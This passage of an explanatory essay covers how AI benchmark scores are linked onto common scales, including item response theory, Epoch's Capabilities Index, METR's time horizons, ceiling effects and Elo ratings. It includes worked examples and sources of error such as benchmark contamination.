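We can compare those two groups only because the extended form begins with the original 72 items. If Russell had replaced the old items with 102 new ones, we could not have told from the British group's average of 70.7 whether its members were better or worse at recognizing faces than the 2006 participants.

Something like this happened with the Intelligence Index, where the best score on version 5 was lower than on an earlier version although the models had not become worse. Artificial Analysis now keeps two indexes. The contents of the Intelligence Index change to match what people currently use models for. The Progress Index, launched alongside version 5, tracks capability over time on one continuous scale.

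Keeping old items adds only a few minutes to a face memory test, but in AI it carries a risk, because developers have had the most time to prepare for the oldest questions. The testing conditions also have to stay the same. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the new index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, so changing the setting can affect the score more than changing the model.

### Linking two tests

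Testers can put scores from different tests on one scale if the tests share items or test-takers. Shared items let them compare two groups of people who took different tests. They can also compare two tests that have no questions in common if some people took both.

Suppose benchmark A has 200 questions and the harder benchmark B has 100. An old model has taken only A, a new one has taken only B, and two others have taken both. If the questions within each benchmark are equally difficult, all have a slope of 1 and guessing never works, the item response curve gives

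ln(P/(1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

where ln is the natural logarithm and P is the share of questions answered correctly. Model 2's scores, 88% on A and 27% on B, become 1.99 and −0.99. B is therefore about 2.99 units harder than A. Model 3's scores give 2.94, and the average is 2.97. With the difficulty of A set at 0, the four models come out as follows.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Ability |
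|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 50% | – | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 3.0 |
| 4 (newest) | – | 88% | 5.0 |

Models 1 and 4 never answered the same question, but the link puts them five units apart. The curve also predicts that Model 4 would score about 99% on A, where the ceiling would hide most of its lead over Model 3.

Linking the benchmarks adds its own error. With this many questions, the standard error is about 0.25 units for the difference in difficulty and about 0.4 units for the distance between Models 1 and 4. The first error grows with each benchmark added to the chain, and after four links of this quality it would be 0.5 units, however many questions the newest benchmark had.

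A single compromised result can distort the ability estimates of other models. Suppose Model 3's developer had trained it on some of A's questions, raising its score on A from 95% to 98% but leaving its score on B at 50%. Based on Model 3's results, B would then look 3.89 units harder than A, and the average would rise to 3.44. Model 4's estimated ability would rise by almost half a unit, although its score had not changed.

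The method relies on a property that the Stata manual calls invariance. If the statistical model fits, items have the same difficulty whichever group takes them, and people have the same ability whichever items they answer. A leaked question violates invariance because it becomes easier for only some AI models.

AI testers can link a new benchmark to old ones without reusing any items by running a saved copy of an old model on the new questions, provided the developer still makes the model available. This gives them an advantage over psychologists, because the saved copy doesn't change, while a person tested in 2006 has since aged and may remember the faces.

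### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the reason for linking AI benchmarks: they tend to saturate within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 benchmarks into one scale. It treats each benchmark much like a single item, with a difficulty D and a slope a. A model with capability C then has an expected score of

1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard. Epoch set the arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. New results can slightly change a model's score even if nobody has retested it.

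The scores come from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and a model needs at least four scores to get an index value. Developers may publish only their best results. Epoch's own tests and the leaderboards partly correct for this, but not for training aimed at particular benchmarks. Epoch has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this training. If so, the index understates how far those models trail closed ones.

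In the Epoch Brief of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names these two as the top models on the index.

Whether five points exceeds the error depends mostly on how unevenly models perform. GPT-5 nano, at 139 on the scale, solved 8% of the private FrontierMath problems, and GPT-5, at 150, solved 29%. A curve through these two results predicts 12% for GPT-5 mini, at 142, but it solved 19%, the score expected of a model at 146. With 290 problems, luck accounts for only about one point on the scale, so GPT-5 mini was probably better at this benchmark than its general level suggests.

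Suppose that a model's results typically stray by five points in this way, independently from one benchmark to the next. The more benchmarks the two models have taken, the more these deviations average out:

| Benchmarks per model | Standard error of the difference | Five-point gap in standard errors | One-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the minimum) | 3.5 points | 1.4 | 0.3 |
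| 8 | 2.5 points | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 41 (all) | 1.1 points | 4.5 | 0.9 |

On this assumption, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra is reliable if both models have results on at least eight benchmarks. In practice they may need more, because a model that is unusually good at one mathematics benchmark is likely to be good at the others. A one-point gap, like the one between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in October, is too small to rank two models even with results on all 41 benchmarks. The rough tie in November therefore doesn't show which of the two leaders is more capable.

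Some of the uncertainty comes from choices in the method. Epoch takes each model's best score on each benchmark, whatever the effort setting, which favours models that testers have run at many settings. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent version, treats every setting as a separate test-taker, adds human baselines and leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy. These choices make its values differ from Epoch's, and it gives an 80% interval for each value.

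It is also doubtful that equal distances on the scale are equal gains in ability. Epoch says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If we stretched the top of the scale and adjusted the curves to match, the statistical model would predict exactly the same scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues on similar grounds that benchmarks can show which model is better but not by how much. This objection wouldn't change the order of the models, but it might undermine a claim that progress has sped up.

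### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. This ties scores to a human population that changes much more slowly than the models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It reports a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. A model may finish such a task much faster than a person would, so the horizon does not show how long the model can work on its own.

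To find the horizon, METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂H − log₂t)))

Here t is the human time, H is the time horizon and β is the slope. With β = 0.7, a model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks succeeds 33% of the time on four-hour tasks and 80% of the time on half-hour tasks.

The human times mostly come from contractors with about five years' experience on average. METR uses the geometric mean of their successful attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these contractors to new hires, since they don't know the project beforehand. Someone already familiar with the project would usually need less time.

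In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for new models. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had just expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks of that length at least some of the time. The model's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the November rate of doubling, that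 interval spans 13 months of progress. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours with that set were unreliable.

Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of human time. A task ten times as long as the current horizon would take each person who attempts it 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach that length in about a year. METR therefore has to rely more on estimates, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

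The new set also includes a few tasks that need judgement, which are even harder to score. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that "hard-to-verify or judgment-laden tasks are much harder to study." In one, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research and had staff mark the results. None of the evaluations was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

Human time may also become a worse measure of difficulty as tasks get longer. Cotra argues that a one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, while a project of many months often consists of shorter pieces that people can do in parallel. A model that can reliably do each piece might complete the project without being much more capable. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested using the time a whole team would need instead.

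Time horizons are uncertain even for shorter tasks:

- METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the limited choice of tasks often leaves an error of a factor of two in both directions. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.
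- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time is more robust because it stays the same if every human time is off by the same factor, though it does change if the error grows with task length. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings. If METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for the longest tasks, only 3.8 of those doublings would be real, and the true doubling time over that range would be about 4.6 months instead of 3.6. ErnestScribbler suspects a related bias, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test this with the published data.

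### Fresh items at the top

A joint scale still needs hard items. The ECI has no maximum, but a model that scored 100% on every benchmark would have no finite estimate, as with any perfect score.

Ceiling effects become a problem well before scores are perfect. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured what the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. The model nearly saturated the tasks, so the paper could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour.

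A joint scale shows when new items are needed and roughly how much precision they would add. In the earlier example, a fifth model with an ability of 8 would score 99.3% on benchmark B, and the standard error of its ability estimate would be 1.2 units. Adding 50 questions with a difficulty of 7 would reduce the error to 0.3, provided their difficulty was known. It would take nearly 1,500 more questions like those in B to do the same.

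Epoch uses a similar rule for its separate indexes of mathematics and software engineering. It gives a model a value only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. Once the leading models score in that range on fewer than two benchmarks, Epoch needs harder ones.

Benchmark makers can also prepare by writing questions for models that don't exist yet. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 equally difficult questions measure precisely only near that difficulty, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range less precisely. On the simple model used above, the equally difficult questions give a standard error of 0.06 for a test-taker whose ability matches their difficulty and 0.39 for one five units stronger. The same number of questions spread evenly over ten units gives about 0.10 through most of the range. The loss of precision at the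 centre is small, so a wide spread suits a population whose ability shifts by several units.

The link between new and old items is also imprecise unless they overlap in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 and two of the 68 Erdős problems. By the method above, the Erdős problems are 7.2 units harder. The standard error is 1.2, about five times that of the link between A and B, because the estimate rests on one failure in Tier 4 and two successes on the Erdős problems. The other models solved none of the Erdős problems, so their results show only that the gap is large.

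Another difficulty is that the hardest items change in kind. As benchmarks saturate, the tests that distinguish the leading models change, from school mathematics in the past to long software tasks now. Krakauer calls this a moving battery. Linking puts the old and new tests on one scale but can't show that they measure the same ability. Benchmarks that span many generations of models would help to check this, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* identifies a shortage of them.

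### Scores without a maximum

Some tasks have no top score, so they can't saturate in the usual way. Elo ratings, which come from chess, compare test-takers with each other instead of with an answer key. The expected share of wins for a player rated R₁ against one rated R₂ is

1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Elo ratings use the item response curve with an opponent in place of an item. When developers release stronger models, those models become stronger opponents, so the test gets harder without anyone writing new questions. Artificial Analysis uses Elo for one part of its index, a test of office work called AA-Briefcase, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest rating, 1,812.

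An Elo rating means little without the ratings of the other models. To keep the scale comparable over time, testers have to leave some old models in the pool, just as Russell kept the original 72 items. Telling close rivals apart also takes many comparisons. A model that wins 55% of the time is 35 points ahead, and it takes about 400 comparisons to distinguish that from an even match. When judges choose the better of two pieces of work, there can still be a ceiling, because the judges may no longer be able to tell which of two excellent reports is better. Epoch leaves Elo-scored benchmarks out of its index because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

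Speed and cost are easier to measure. GPT-6.1 Sol scores three points below Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index but costs $1.27 per task instead of $10.04. If both models scored 100%, cost would still distinguish them, but by efficiency rather than by the difficulty of the problems they can solve.

Open-ended engineering tasks, such as one in which Claude Opus 4.6 made code run 427 times faster, come closer to measuring difficulty, but someone has to work out what a higher number represents. Testers could divide such a task into pass-or-fail items, such as speedups of 4, 40 and 400 times, and measure how long skilled people take to achieve each one. The results would then fit on a joint scale, and testers could add a harder item whenever a model passed the hardest one. The items would not be independent, however, because a model that achieves a speedup of 400 times has also passed the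 items for 4 and 40.
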